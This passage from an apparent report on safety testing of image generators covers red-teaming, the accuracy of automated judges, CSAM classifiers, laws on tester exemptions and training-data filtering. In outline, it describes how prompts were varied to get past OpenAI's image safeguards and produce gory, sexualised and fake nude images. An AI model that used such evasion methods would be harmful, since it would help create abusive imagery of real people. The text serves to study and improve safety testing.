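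If the increase is real, nobody knows its cause. According to Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google*, White Circle suggests two possible explanations but has no evidence for either: more capable models may be better at following unusual instructions, or developers may have put capability ahead of safety.

The two tests are compatible, because a fixed set of prompts can miss an increase like this. Suppose an old model fails on 100 kinds of prompt, and the fixed set contains 20 of them. The developer repairs 15 of the 20, but other changes to the model introduce 30 new kinds of failure outside the set. Failures on the fixed set fall from 20 to five, while the total rises from 100 to 115. The more often a developer uses the same set to guide repairs, the less the developer can learn from it about other prompts. There is no proof that this happened with Flare, but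 OpenAI's test could not have ruled it out.

Fixed prompt sets are still useful. Giving two models the same prompts removes one source of chance from the comparison, and developers can rerun old prompts to check whether old failures have come back. A fresh search does neither well because its prompts change between runs. A developer who wants to know whether a new model is safer needs both a fixed set and a fresh search.

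### Repairing what testers find

Finding a failure helps users only if the developer fixes it, and a fix can be much narrower than the problem. One example is Mindgard's altered joke prompt, which made ChatGPT produce gory and sexualised pictures (TechCentral.ie, *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible*, June 19, 2026).

According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT Creating Fake...*, Mindgard reported the problem to OpenAI in May and received an automated reply. The researchers believe OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but they found that minor changes got around the block. OpenAI announced additional safeguards after the BBC contacted it.

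Mindgard had a similar dispute with OpenAI earlier, after finding a way to make ChatGPT produce fake nude pictures of real people. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, but Mindgard said another method still worked and supplied a new example.

The prompt that caused the failure was only slightly different from one many people were already using. Blocking that exact prompt would let the model pass any later test that used it, but would not block similar prompts. A developer can check for this after a repair by testing many variations of the prompt, preferably ones that the people who made the repair haven't seen. This check still covers only the variations somebody thought of. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, said his researchers might have found worse pictures if they had kept looking.

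### How instructions shape the results

Red-teamers look for what they are asked to look for. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examined 228 past exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. It found that instructions differed in 13 respects, including length, the range of harms, and whether they defined harm or gave examples. Some exercises only told people to make the system behave badly, while others gave them detailed lists of categories.

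To see whether this matters, the researchers ran a simulation with language models. They took the instructions from five real exercises and rewrote each for three kinds of harm and three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. A language model followed each version to write 100 attacks, and the researchers tried every attack on five language models, including the one that wrote them. Of these 22,500 tests, 20,812 had usable results.

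| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Broad harm named | 18.3% |
| Narrower harm named | 16.1% |
| One specific harm named | 17.3% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm | 15.1% |
| Without definitions of harm | 18.7% |

Some individual differences are larger than the averages suggest. For physical harm on GLM-5.2, the largest of the five targets, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named the general category and 5.3% when they named one specific danger. The researchers think the specific wording triggered refusals. Testing with only the specific instructions would have made the model look much safer than testing with the general ones.

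Feffer and colleagues conclude that what an exercise covers depends largely on how it is designed, and that a success rate means little without the instructions behind it. They are right that design matters, but most of the effects were modest. The four properties in the table together explained about 6% of the variation in results. A typical change in the kind of harm would move a success rate from 17% to about 20%, and a typical change of target model would move it to about 21%.

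The effect of examples and definitions is also less certain than the table suggests. Some of the five original sets of instructions had examples and others didn't, but another difference between the sets may be responsible. Both the attackers and the targets were language models. Feffer and colleagues repeated the main results with a more capable model, but say that such simulations can't replace studies of human testers. Nobody has yet run the equivalent experiment with image models.

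Adversarial Nibbler weakly suggests that scoring rules affect which harms red-teamers find in image models. The organisers suggested four broad categories of harm and awarded points for images that raters agreed were unsafe. Participants marked 55% of their submissions as sexual and 2% as hateful. The models may fail more often on sexual content, or sexual images may be the easiest way to earn points.

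### Objections and defences

Some researchers suspect that red-teaming is mostly for show. In a 2024 survey, Feffer and others asked whether it was "security theater", which reassures the public without making anyone safer, and criticized its lack of structure and common standards. Two years later, Feffer and colleagues still found published reports that mention red-teaming without describing the testers' instructions. The developer usually chooses the testers, decides how long they have and what to publish, and can ignore their advice, as OpenAI largely did with advice about faces in DALL·E 2.

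Denis Shilov, White Circle's founder, objects that the laboratories test their own systems, publish their own results and set their own standards. Infobae's *Un método de ataque logró que ChatGPT generara desnudos en el 13%* (2026) reports that he wants governments to require independent tests. His colleague Dmitrii Kharlapenko adds that the field has no agreed minimum standard for testing image models. White Circle might well profit if governments required independent tests, but the contrast between its results and OpenAI's is a good argument for them.

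Red-teaming can also hurt the people who do it. Jim Nightingale, who found the ChatGPT failure for Mindgard, said that some of the pictures left him "shaken, and in tears". Participants in Adversarial Nibbler received support materials and advice to stop if they became uncomfortable. Participants on the platform that hosted the competition normally check one another's work, but Quaye and colleagues considered it unethical to require that with such pictures, so they hired trained raters with access to support. Each submission received five verdicts, and each verdict took about five minutes, so the 1,518 submissions required more than 600 hours of looking at this material.

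Automation reduces researchers' exposure to harmful material but doesn't end it. Kharlapenko and colleagues labelled about 1,300 images themselves because they could not trust a program's labels without checking them. Feffer and colleagues used only automated attackers, but still had to read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm when they reviewed the results.

Red-teaming finds failures nobody knew to test for, such as a model undressing patients in medical scenes or drawing celebrities nobody asked for. Developers can write tests for these failures only after someone notices them. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the nonprofit Humane Intelligence and was not involved in Mindgard's work, called the developers' task "mountainous" because new protections often lead people to invent new ways around them. That is a reason to keep searching after release and to distrust any developer who treats one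 unsuccessful search as proof of safety. Red-teaming is still worth doing, since the testers' discoveries about DALL·E 3 led OpenAI to add specific safeguards.

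## Can the test images be judged reliably?

Every violation rate depends on which images the judge counts as violations. People can judge a few thousand images, but not the millions in a large test, so developers leave most of the judging to software. The software's mistakes limit what the test can show. Ma and colleagues measured a success rate for Stable Diffusion 3.5 that differed 28-fold depending on which program judged the images.

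### Rare violations and false alarms

A judge can miss a violation or flag an acceptable image. Recall is the share of violations that the judge flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable images that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged images that are violations.

Precision depends on how common violations are as well as on the judge. Suppose a developer generates a million images, one in 10,000 is a violation, and the judge has 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate. The judge flags 90 of the 100 violations and 9,999 of the 999,900 acceptable images. That makes 10,089 alarms, or about 112 for each true one. In general, if *q* is the share of images that are violations, *r* is the recall and *f* is the false-alarm rate,

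precision = *rq* / (*rq* + *f*(1 − *q*))

The table applies this formula to the same judge.

| Violations among the images | Precision | Alarms for each true one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98.9% | 1.01 |
| 1 in 10 | 90.9% | 1.1 |
| 1 in 100 | 47.6% | 2.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% | 12 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 112 |

In the last row, the judge flags 1.009% of the images, about a hundred times the true violation rate. A developer who knows the judge's error rates can correct for this:

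*q* = (flagged share − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

But the correction works only if the developer knows *f* very precisely. If *f* is 1% and the developer believes it is 0.98%, the formula gives more than three times the true rate. If the developer believes it is 1.02%, it gives a negative rate. To measure *f* to within 0.01 percentage points, people would have to check the judge's verdicts on about 3.8 million acceptable images, nearly four times the number of images in the test.

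Having people check the alarms is much easier. At five seconds each, 10,089 alarms take about 14 hours. But the ten violations that the judge missed are among almost 990,000 unflagged images, and a person would have to look through about 256,000 of those for a 95% chance of finding even one. Developers therefore have to measure recall on a separate collection with many known violations, and those violations may not resemble the ones in the new test.

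False alarms matter even in tests designed to cause violations. OpenAI acknowledges in the ChatGPT Images 2.5 system card that its automatic labels may contain errors. The Sunburst version produced safe images for 77% of prompts. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of those images, its mistakes would account for nearly 0.8 percentage points of the 1.09% failure rate. The comparison between the old and new versions is still fair if the judge makes the same mistakes on both, but it may make different mistakes on a newer model's more realistic images.

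### How accurate are the usual judges?

Kharlapenko and colleagues at White Circle tested five common judging programs by comparing their verdicts with the team's own labels for the roughly 1,300 images. The team had sorted the images into explicit violations, borderline cases, and weak or no violations, and counted only the explicit violations as positive.

Two of the programs, InternVL2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, are general models that can interpret images. NudeNet looks for exposed body parts, CLIP-NSFW is a small classifier for sexual images, and Q16-CLIP looks for inappropriate images of all kinds. The table gives each program's precision, then its recall, for images of nudity.

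| Judge | Nano Banana Pro | DALL·E 3 | GPT-Image-2 | Nano Banana 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51% / 73% | 67% / 70% | 68% / 71% | 56% / 91% |
| InternVL2 | 19% / 88% | 35% / 79% | 33% / 95% | 29% / 95% |
| CLIP-NSFW | 23% / 27% | 25% / 11% | 63% / 57% | 28% / 77% |
| Q16-CLIP | 16% / 81% | 27% / 57% | 80% / 19% | 22% / 9% |
| NudeNet | 60% / 12% | 67% / 8% | 71% / 24% | 17% / 5% |

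NudeNet missed at least three quarters of the violations on every system. InternVL2 found most of them, but about two thirds or more of the images it flagged were not violations.

The number of images a judge flags, divided by the true number of violations, equals its recall divided by its precision. For NudeNet on DALL·E 3 that is 0.08 / 0.67, so a tester who relied on it would report about an eighth of the true rate. For InternVL2 on Nano Banana 2 it is 0.95 / 0.29, so the reported rate would be more than three times the true one. CLIP-NSFW's total on GPT-Image-2 is within 10% of the true number only because its errors nearly cancel out. It misses 43% of the violations, and 37% of the images it flags are not violations.

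Gemini did best overall, but it had the advantage of detailed written criteria, which the researchers had revised after looking at its mistakes in trial runs. The other programs used settings from earlier papers. Even so, between a third and a half of the images Gemini flagged were not violations. The researchers therefore used it to pick out possible violations and had people confirm the ones behind their main results.

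Gemini did worse on other kinds of harm. In a set of 433 DALL·E 3 images of violence, self-injury, suicide and hate, 49% of the images it flagged were violations (precision), and it caught 69% of all violations (recall). For suicide, it caught only 37%. Violations were common in this set, making up 88 of the 433 images. They would be rarer in a random sample of ordinary requests, so precision would be far lower there with the same recall and false-alarm rate.

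### How weak judges inflate success rates

A judge's false alarms distort test results more when software searches for prompts that produce violations, because the search keeps any prompt whose image the judge flags as a violation. If the judge mistakes beige cloth for skin, the software can end up generating prompts for beige cloth and reporting a high success rate.

Kharlapenko and colleagues found large gaps of this kind when they changed only the judge, using Gemini to rescore the output of three older attack methods. In one run, the original judge had counted every attempt as a success and Gemini counted none. In another, successes fell from 55 of 75 prompts to five. In the third, NudeNet had counted 17 of 33 prompts as successes, but Gemini accepted only three of 990 images, so at most three prompts could still count.

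The third run used a method that Cao and colleagues had reported to succeed 31% of the time on DALL·E 3. When Kharlapenko and colleagues replaced the original judge with Gemini to guide the search, the share of violating images rose from 0.3% to 1.7%. The weak original judge had therefore both inflated the method's measured success rate and led the search away from real violations.

The rescored runs are good evidence that much of the published success came from weak judges. But weak judges may not fully explain why the older methods almost never succeeded on commercial models in White Circle's tests. DALL·E 3's safeguards may have improved since the original studies. White Circle also sets a high bar for counting an image as a violation, and a developer whose policy forbids borderline nudity would count more violations in the same pictures.

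A judge that misses many harmful images can make an unsafe model look safe, while one that flags many harmless images can lead staff to try to fix failures that don't exist.

### How often do people agree?

Researchers check software against human verdicts, but people disagree with one another. The usual measure of agreement among several raters is Fleiss' kappa:

*κ* = (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*)

*A* is the share of verdict pairs that agree, and *E* is the share that would agree by chance, given how often the raters use each label. Complete agreement gives 1, and agreement at the level of chance gives 0.

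The correction for chance matters most when one label is common. Suppose raters judge 20% of images to be violations and 80% to be acceptable. Two raters assigning labels at random in those proportions would agree 0.2² + 0.8² = 68% of the time. If the raters actually agree 80% of the time, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. In this example, when one rater calls an image a violation, a second rater agrees only half the time, despite the 80% agreement overall.

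Agreement (kappa) among White Circle's raters was between 0.46 and 0.57 for nudity, 0.38 for self-injury, 0.37 for graphic violence, 0.34 for suicide and 0.24 for hate. The raters all came from the team that wrote the study and probably understood the rules in much the same way, so raters with less in common would probably disagree more. Low agreement also makes a judge's scores harder to interpret, since some of Gemini's apparent errors may be on images that people disagreed about too.

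Asking more people makes the verdict steadier, but the developer still has to choose a rule for combining their answers. Suppose 30% of people would call a picture a violation, and five random people judge it. At least one of them will object 83% of the time, at least three will object 16% of the time, and all five will object about once in 400 times. The verdict therefore depends mostly on whether the rule requires one objection, a majority or unanimity.

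A majority judgment can also hide consistent differences between groups. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), Rastogi, Teh and colleagues built DIVE, a dataset in which many people of different ages, genders and ethnic backgrounds rated pictures from 1,000 prompts. The groups perceived harm differently, and the size of the difference depended on the context.

If all members of a small group see a picture as an insult and nobody else does, a majority vote will usually approve the picture. Software trained on the majority's labels will then approve similar pictures every time. Such software could miss, for example, the pictures of cats' eyes that worried some participants in Adversarial Nibbler's African round. A developer can report results separately for each group of raters, but must still decide how much weight to give each group's objections.

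### How OpenAI built a judge for sexual images

Developers can improve a judge considerably if they find out why it fails. OpenAI described doing this with DALL·E 3's classifier for sexual images, which combines CLIP's image encoder with a small model that turns the encoder's output into a safety score.

OpenAI needed many labelled pictures to train the small classifier. At first, it labelled a picture unsafe if a text filter had marked the prompt as unsafe. But unsafe prompts often produced harmless pictures, so the classifier learned from wrong labels.

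To clean up the labels, OpenAI ran the pictures through a Microsoft image-screening service. The service's yes-or-no classifications were unreliable, but it also gave each picture a confidence score. Staff checked 1,024 pictures by hand to choose the score that would separate sexual images from acceptable ones, and OpenAI relabelled the rest automatically.

The classifier also missed pictures in which only a small area was sexual. To train it on such pictures, OpenAI pasted sexual pictures over 20% of the area of acceptable ones. The classifier could have learned to recognize the pasted rectangle instead of its content, so OpenAI also made copies with an acceptable picture pasted in the same place.

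Finally, the classifier had been scoring only the central square of each picture, which left out the ends of wide or tall ones. OpenAI changed it to score three sections and keep the highest score.

The table shows the results after each change. All 64 hard images are violations, and in many of them the sexual content fills only a small area.

| Version of the classifier | Acceptable images flagged | Violations found, images from early users | Violations found, 64 hard images |
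|---|---|---|---|
| Labels from prompts | 22.3% | 73.5% | 1.6% |
| Better training settings | 16.9% | 83.0% | 10.9% |
| Labels cleaned | 9.6% | 89.8% | 37.5% |
| More cleaned data | 10.6% | 92.5% | 48.4% |
| Pasted examples added | 10.4% | 92.5% | 64.1% |
| Three sections scored | 10.4% | 93.9% | 78.1% |

The classifier detected 50 of the 64 hard images, up from one, while false alarms fell by more than half. Adding the pasted examples did not change recall on the early users' images, but it helped the classifier find ten more of the hard ones. A developer who looked only at overall recall would have concluded that adding the examples was useless.

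The last version still missed 14 of the 64. With so few images, its true recall on similar ones could be from about 67% to 86%. It also flagged about one in ten acceptable images. That rate would produce many false alarms if it applied to ordinary requests, but the test images may have been harder to judge than most.

OpenAI used this classifier to block images and to guide DALL·E 3 away from sexual content, and it also used image classifiers to score its tests. If the same classifier is used both as a safeguard and to score the test, the test will miss the same violations as the safeguard. A developer can avoid this by scoring the test with a different judge, preferably one trained on different data, and by having people check a sample.

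Telling the judge what to look for helps with harms other than nudity. Zhang and colleagues found that existing programs could not recognize all 14 kinds of risky image in their collection. For each prompt, they had people write down which visible elements made the resulting pictures risky, then asked a small general model whether a new picture contained those elements. The model was right 91.8% of the time on average.

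This method suits a fixed set of prompts whose likely harms people have already described. It can't recognize a harm that nobody expected, so it would be little use for innocent prompts or a fresh search. The 8.2% error rate is several times the violation rate that OpenAI reported for its newer models, so people would still need to check the results.

### Precision in tests and in live use

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card describing the design, performance and limitations of a new classifier for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Companies usually find known abuse images by comparing digital fingerprints, but a newly generated image has no fingerprint on file, so they need a classifier to recognize it. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), no developer had published a model card for such a classifier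 before. ROOST makes free safety software and worked with OpenAI on the launch.

In the card, OpenAI explains why precision on a prepared test set can differ greatly from precision in live use. A difference in how common violations are can cause a large gap on its own. With 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, precision is 98.9% if half of the images are violations, but only 0.9% if one in 10,000 is. A company that planned its review staff around the 98.9% figure would have far too few reviewers.

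In a prepared test, the developer knows which images are violations and can count how many the classifier misses. In live use, reviewers can measure precision by checking the flagged images, but nobody knows how many violations went unflagged.

OpenAI also compared the new classifier with its existing one on images that users had uploaded. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports the company's estimates that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images while finding about the same number of abusive ones, and that a flagged image would be about twice as likely to show abuse. The second estimate follows from the first, because finding the same number of abusive images with 52% as many flags multiplies precision, the share of flagged images that show abuse, by 1 / 0.52, or about 1.9. These estimates don't establish the precision itself,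 which could have risen from 1% to 2% or from 40% to 77%.

Other companies got varied results in early trials. Reviewers at fal, which hosts image and video models, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM. At invideo AI, which makes video software, one flagged case in four led to a ban. The two rates aren't directly comparable because a reviewer can confirm a violation without banning anyone, and because the companies' users and images differ.

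Recall also varied between groups of children. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the classifier's main signal detected about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the card. The signal was therefore about 2.5 to 4 times as likely to miss an image tagged as showing a Black child. OpenAI also reports weaker results for the youngest children and has not tested the classifier on video.

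When the classifier's recall is lower for one group, a clean result gives a weaker limit on that group's violation rate. If the classifier flags none of *n* images, the upper bound on the violation rate is 3/*n* divided by the recall. That is 4.9/*n* for the group with 61.3% recall, and between 3.3/*n* and 3.6/*n* for the other groups. An average over all groups would hide this difference. Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI for publishing the gap in recall and expect it to investigate the cause. They suspect that other classifiers have similar biases, but other developers publish no comparable figures.

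OpenAI trained and tested its classifier for child sexual abuse material on restricted data from past cases, with help from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US organization that receives reports of such material. Developers without access to this data can combine a nudity detector with software that estimates age, according to Tech Policy Press, but this misses some abuse that a classifier trained on real cases can recognize. OpenAI has called for shared, independent tests of all such classifiers, and ROOST has started research into their accuracy. Few outside researchers could run such tests themselves, because possessing the images is a crime in most countries.

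## What does the law forbid testers to generate?

In many countries, making or possessing child sexual abuse material is a crime whatever the purpose, so a developer can't simply prompt a model for such an image to see whether it complies. This is the most serious kind of violation, and developers can test for it least directly. Most of the images they test for are legal to make, so a red-teamer who gets a gory picture out of a model can usually record the failure, delete the picture and carry on.

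### The United States

Two federal statutes cover generated sexual images of minors. In 2002, the Supreme Court struck down a ban on images that merely appeared to show minors, because it included pictures that were not obscene and involved no real child. Congress passed narrower rules the following year. One statute covers computer-generated images that an ordinary viewer couldn't distinguish from photographs of a real minor, and altered images that show an identifiable child. The other covers obscene images of minors, including drawings, whether or not the child exists. Possession alone can bring ten years in prison.

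Neither statute makes an exception for safety testing. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant acted knowingly, and both statutes have a defence for people who possessed fewer than three images and promptly destroyed or reported them. These rules might protect a developer whose test produced an illegal image by accident. They are less reassuring for a large test, even one that isn't meant to produce illegal images. If one image in 100,000 were illegal, a million test images would include about ten, too many for the defence to apply.

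Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, wants Congress to create a safe harbour, a rule that protects testers from prosecution if they meet certain conditions. In Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, she argues that the law should encourage the big companies to make their models as safe as possible, because tens of millions of people use them every day. Arkansas has exempted testers from its own law, but a state can't protect anyone from federal charges.

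Pfefferkorn made the case again in the *New York Times* in January 2026, after Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, had produced sexualised images of people without their consent. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* quotes her as writing that current law doesn't correctly distinguish well-meaning testers from malicious users, and that this frightens companies away from testing. According to Newser, she cited as a precedent the Justice Department's 2022 move to protect good-faith computer security researchers after major hacks by Russian adversaries.

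The precedent is helpful but imperfect. A security researcher can often demonstrate a weakness without stealing anything, but a successful test of an image model produces material that the law forbids. The department can also withdraw a prosecution policy more easily than Congress can repeal a statute.

Other researchers have asked AI companies for protection. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* describes an open letter from March 2024, in which more than 350 researchers and advocates called for a safe harbour for outside evaluators, who risk legal action if they break a company's terms of use. A safe harbour would help people who test for most kinds of harmful image, but not those who test for images that are illegal to generate, because a company can't waive the criminal law.

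Recent bills in Congress mostly address other problems. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists a House bill to prohibit child pornography made with AI. It would add an offence rather than a defence for testers, and had not advanced past introduction by June. BillTrack50's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025) summarises a bill that passed the Senate in May 2026 and would protect approved cloud companies that store abuse images for the police. Lawmakers will therefore consider a narrow exemption, but this one doesn't cover model testers. No federal safe harbour for testers appears to have become law.

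Testers have more freedom with sexual images of adults. The Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people, including generated ones, without their consent, but a tester who publishes nothing doesn't break it.

### The United Kingdom

British law has covered realistic computer-made images since 1994, when Parliament added "pseudo-photographs" to the Protection of Children Act 1978. A later act covers less realistic pictures, such as cartoons. In Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, the lawyer Daniel Jackson points out that it can be unclear which act applies to a picture that looks almost real. Possessing the picture is illegal under either, so this uncertainty doesn't help a tester.

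On November 12, 2025, the UK government proposed a defence for authorised testers in an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill. According to the government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), companies either couldn't test legally or took a significant legal risk if they did, so they couldn't tell when their safeguards failed or whether a repair had worked. The bill, already before Parliament, contained a power to authorise tests as part of investigating programs for making abuse images. The amendment extended this power to testing whether any technology could be used to make them. It also added extreme pornography and intimate images of adults who haven't consented to the kinds of image covered.

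The bill became law on April 29, 2026, as the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, and its testing provisions took effect on June 29. The Act lets a minister create the defence through regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve, but it does not itself make testing legal. Only people or organisations that the minister then authorises can use the defence. The government does not appear to have published any regulations or authorised anyone yet. If it has not, a British developer who ran such a test today would face the same risk as in 2025.

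The act also leaves most of the conditions to the regulations. Ministers can charge testers fees, suspend or withdraw an authorisation, and make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. The government announced the plan in *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), naming AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works to remove abuse images from the internet, as possible testers. It promised a group of experts to help design safeguards against leaks and support the researchers' wellbeing.

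The act also creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a program designed to produce abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. This offence was not yet in force in August 2026. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) says it won't criminalise AI developers, because it targets people who optimise models for this purpose. But testing whether an open-weight model's safeguards survive modification requires modifying the model, which might count as adapting a program for the forbidden use. The testing defence can cover this offence.

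The defence will apply across the UK. Scottish ministers must be consulted but have no veto, and they accepted this because separate rules could delay authorisations, according to the Scottish Parliament's *Third supplementary Legislative Consent Memorandum for the Crime and Policing Bill* (2026). A committee of that parliament pointed out that Scottish legislators would have no formal role in scrutinising the regulations.

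### The European Union

The EU sets minimum rules, and each member state writes its own criminal law. A 2011 directive requires every state to punish the production and possession of child sexual abuse images, and its definition includes realistic images of children who don't exist. The directive applies to acts committed "without right", which, according to its introduction, lets states provide a defence for medical, scientific or similar purposes.

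A member state could therefore exempt safety testing without waiting for a change in EU law, but it doesn't have to. The same test may be lawful in one country and a crime in another, which complicates testing for a company with engineers in both. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing, but it contains no defence to national laws on abuse images.

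### Inferring the risk from lawful tests

Without an exemption, developers and child-safety groups have to rely on indirect evidence, such as the training data. Companies compare the digital fingerprints of training images with those of known abuse images, usually through an organisation that is allowed to hold the fingerprints. In 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory used this method and others to examine LAION-5B, a public list of links to more than five billion images that developers had used to train versions of Stable Diffusion. Child-protection organisations confirmed that about 1,000 of the images he flagged were abuse material.

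Finding such images is a reason to remove them and to distrust models trained on them. A search that finds none is less informative, because fingerprints miss uncatalogued images and a model can generate things that its training data didn't show.

Developers can also test the lawful abilities that a forbidden image would combine. They can measure separately whether a model produces sexual images of adults and whether it draws children realistically in ordinary scenes. A model that does both well may be able to combine them, so the developer should treat it as a risk even without direct proof. This is one reason to keep the two kinds of image apart in training data.

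Concluding that a model can't produce the illegal images is harder to justify. If a model refuses or fails to produce sexual images of adults, the risk is probably lower, but the small models that Park and colleagues trained had abilities that ordinary prompts didn't reveal. Someone with an open-weight model can also add a missing ability through further training. Success on each part separately doesn't prove that a model can combine them, since models fail at some combinations for reasons nobody can yet predict.

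The safety stack is easier to examine than the image model. A developer can test the prompt checks without creating a picture by disconnecting the model, sending forbidden requests and counting how many get through. This shows how well the checks recognize those requests, but not what the model would have drawn for the ones they missed. A developer also can't assume that an output check that catches most sexual images of adults will do equally well with images of children. OpenAI's specialized classifier performed differently even between groups of children.

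None of these indirect methods gives a violation rate, or even an upper bound on one, because the developer has no test images to count. The developer therefore can't use them to support a claim that the model produces illegal images less than once in a thousand attempts, or that a repair has halved the rate. They can still help the developer decide that a model is too risky to release, or choose which safeguards to strengthen.

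*How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, guidance from an industry group called the Tech Coalition, advises companies to imitate how offenders behave while staying within the law. Testers can do both for most harms, but the law rules out the most realistic test for child sexual abuse material.

### Should testers have an exemption?

The main argument for an exemption is that the public gets the model whether or not anyone has tested it. Offenders will try it regardless of the law, so a ban on testing mostly restrains people who would fix the problems they found. Pfefferkorn and the UK government both make similar arguments. Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister who presented the amendment, told the House of Lords that the defence could help companies "identify weaknesses and design out harmful outputs", according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill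 Debate* (2025). The Internet Watch Foundation also supported the change. Its analysts assessed 6,310 illegal AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026).

The objections to an exemption come largely from people who favour one but want it narrow. The most basic is that testing creates illegal material, which could leak or resemble a real child. How much this matters depends on the law's purpose. If the law is meant to protect the child in the picture, an image that depicts no real child and that the tester deletes at once does little harm. But as Mondaq describes, lawmakers increasingly justify these offences by the wider danger to the public, and on that view every additional image adds to the harm.

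A tester can limit the number of illegal images by stopping at the first violation, or after 300 attempts if there is none. If the judge catches every violation, the test creates at most one illegal image. A run with no violations puts the violation rate for that kind of prompt below about 1%, and a single violation is enough to show that the model needs repair. Measuring the rate precisely, or comparing two versions of the model, would mean creating more illegal images.

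Testers would also risk the serious psychological harm that police officers and content moderators often suffer from seeing abuse images.

The third worry is abuse of the exemption. A person caught with illegal images might claim to have been testing a model. Requiring authorisation in advance deals with this, because an offender can't invent a licence after an arrest. An authorised tester might also be careless with what a test produced. The UK government acknowledged this danger in its memorandum and kept the option of criminal penalties for it. Requiring authorisation may exclude independent researchers, especially if fees are high, and they sometimes find failures that developers miss. A safe harbour for anyone acting in good faith would include them, but courts would then have to judge each tester's intentions.

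Some campaigners think the British plan requires too little of companies, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. The act permits testing but doesn't require it, and a company might prefer not to learn what its model can do. Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, proposed requiring providers of online services to assess the risk of their products generating abuse images and report any risk to the regulator, Ofcom, within two working days. Her text appears in the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* amendment papers but is not in the act's section on image generators.

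In January 2026, an MP asked Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, about making tests compulsory. He made no commitment but replied that "no option is off the table" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In February, he told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that British regulators mostly check AI products for legal compliance after release (transcript of *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). The government's AI Security Institute examines some models before release, but Britain has no general system of pre-release approval like the one for medicines.

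## Can developers limit what a model is able to draw?

Testers leave most combinations untried, and the law bars them from running the most direct test for abuse images. Developers therefore also try to limit what the model can draw, so that they have fewer kinds of harmful image to test for. They can remove pictures from the training data, alter the trained network, or restrict the prompts it receives.

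Removing a concept barely reduces the number of possible images. In the worked example with 50 billion scenes, deleting 20 of the 2,000 subjects would still leave 49.5 billion. Developers hope that the missing 500 million contained most of the violations, and that the model can't recreate the deleted subjects from what remains.

### Filtering the training data

Before training DALL·E 2, OpenAI removed sexual and violent pictures from a collection of hundreds of millions of captioned images. It built its own classifiers to find them:

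1. Staff defined each category and gathered a few hundred examples of pictures that did and didn't belong to it.
2. They set an early classifier to flag nearly every violation, along with many acceptable pictures. People labelled what it flagged, and training on these labels reduced the false alarms.
3. To find violations that the classifier missed, staff trained hundreds of versions on different parts of the labelled data and noted which violations the versions tended to overlook. They then searched the full collection for similar pictures, and people labelled those too.
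4. Staff ran the finished classifiers on the whole collection, again with a setting that favoured catching violations over sparing acceptable pictures.

The filters removed about 5% of the collection, or at least ten million pictures, most of which did not break OpenAI's policy. OpenAI accepted this because it is much easier to train a model on more pictures later than to remove something it has already learned.

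To check the effect of filtering, OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier model, GLIDE, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. When asked for explicit or graphic pictures, the filtered copy generally produced milder ones. It was also more biased. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered copy drew more men than women, and the filtered copy drew almost only men.

OpenAI suspected that the collection showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers might also be biased. Captions supported the suspicion, since filtering had cut the frequency of the word "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. If the two words had been equally common before, "woman" would now appear about 91 times for every 100 appearances of "man". That shift looks too small to explain the pictures of chief executives, so the filters may have affected some contexts much more than others.

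OpenAI corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining pictures more weight in training. It trained another classifier to guess whether a picture came from the full or the filtered collection, using equal samples of both. Each picture's weight was

weight = *P*(full | picture) / *P*(filtered | picture)

If the filters remove three quarters of all beach photographs and almost nothing else, beach photographs are about four times as common in the full collection as in the filtered one. The classifier gives a beach photograph an 80% probability of coming from the full collection, so its weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and each surviving beach photograph counts four times. OpenAI deliberately kept this classifier simple because a more powerful one might have learned to copy the filters.

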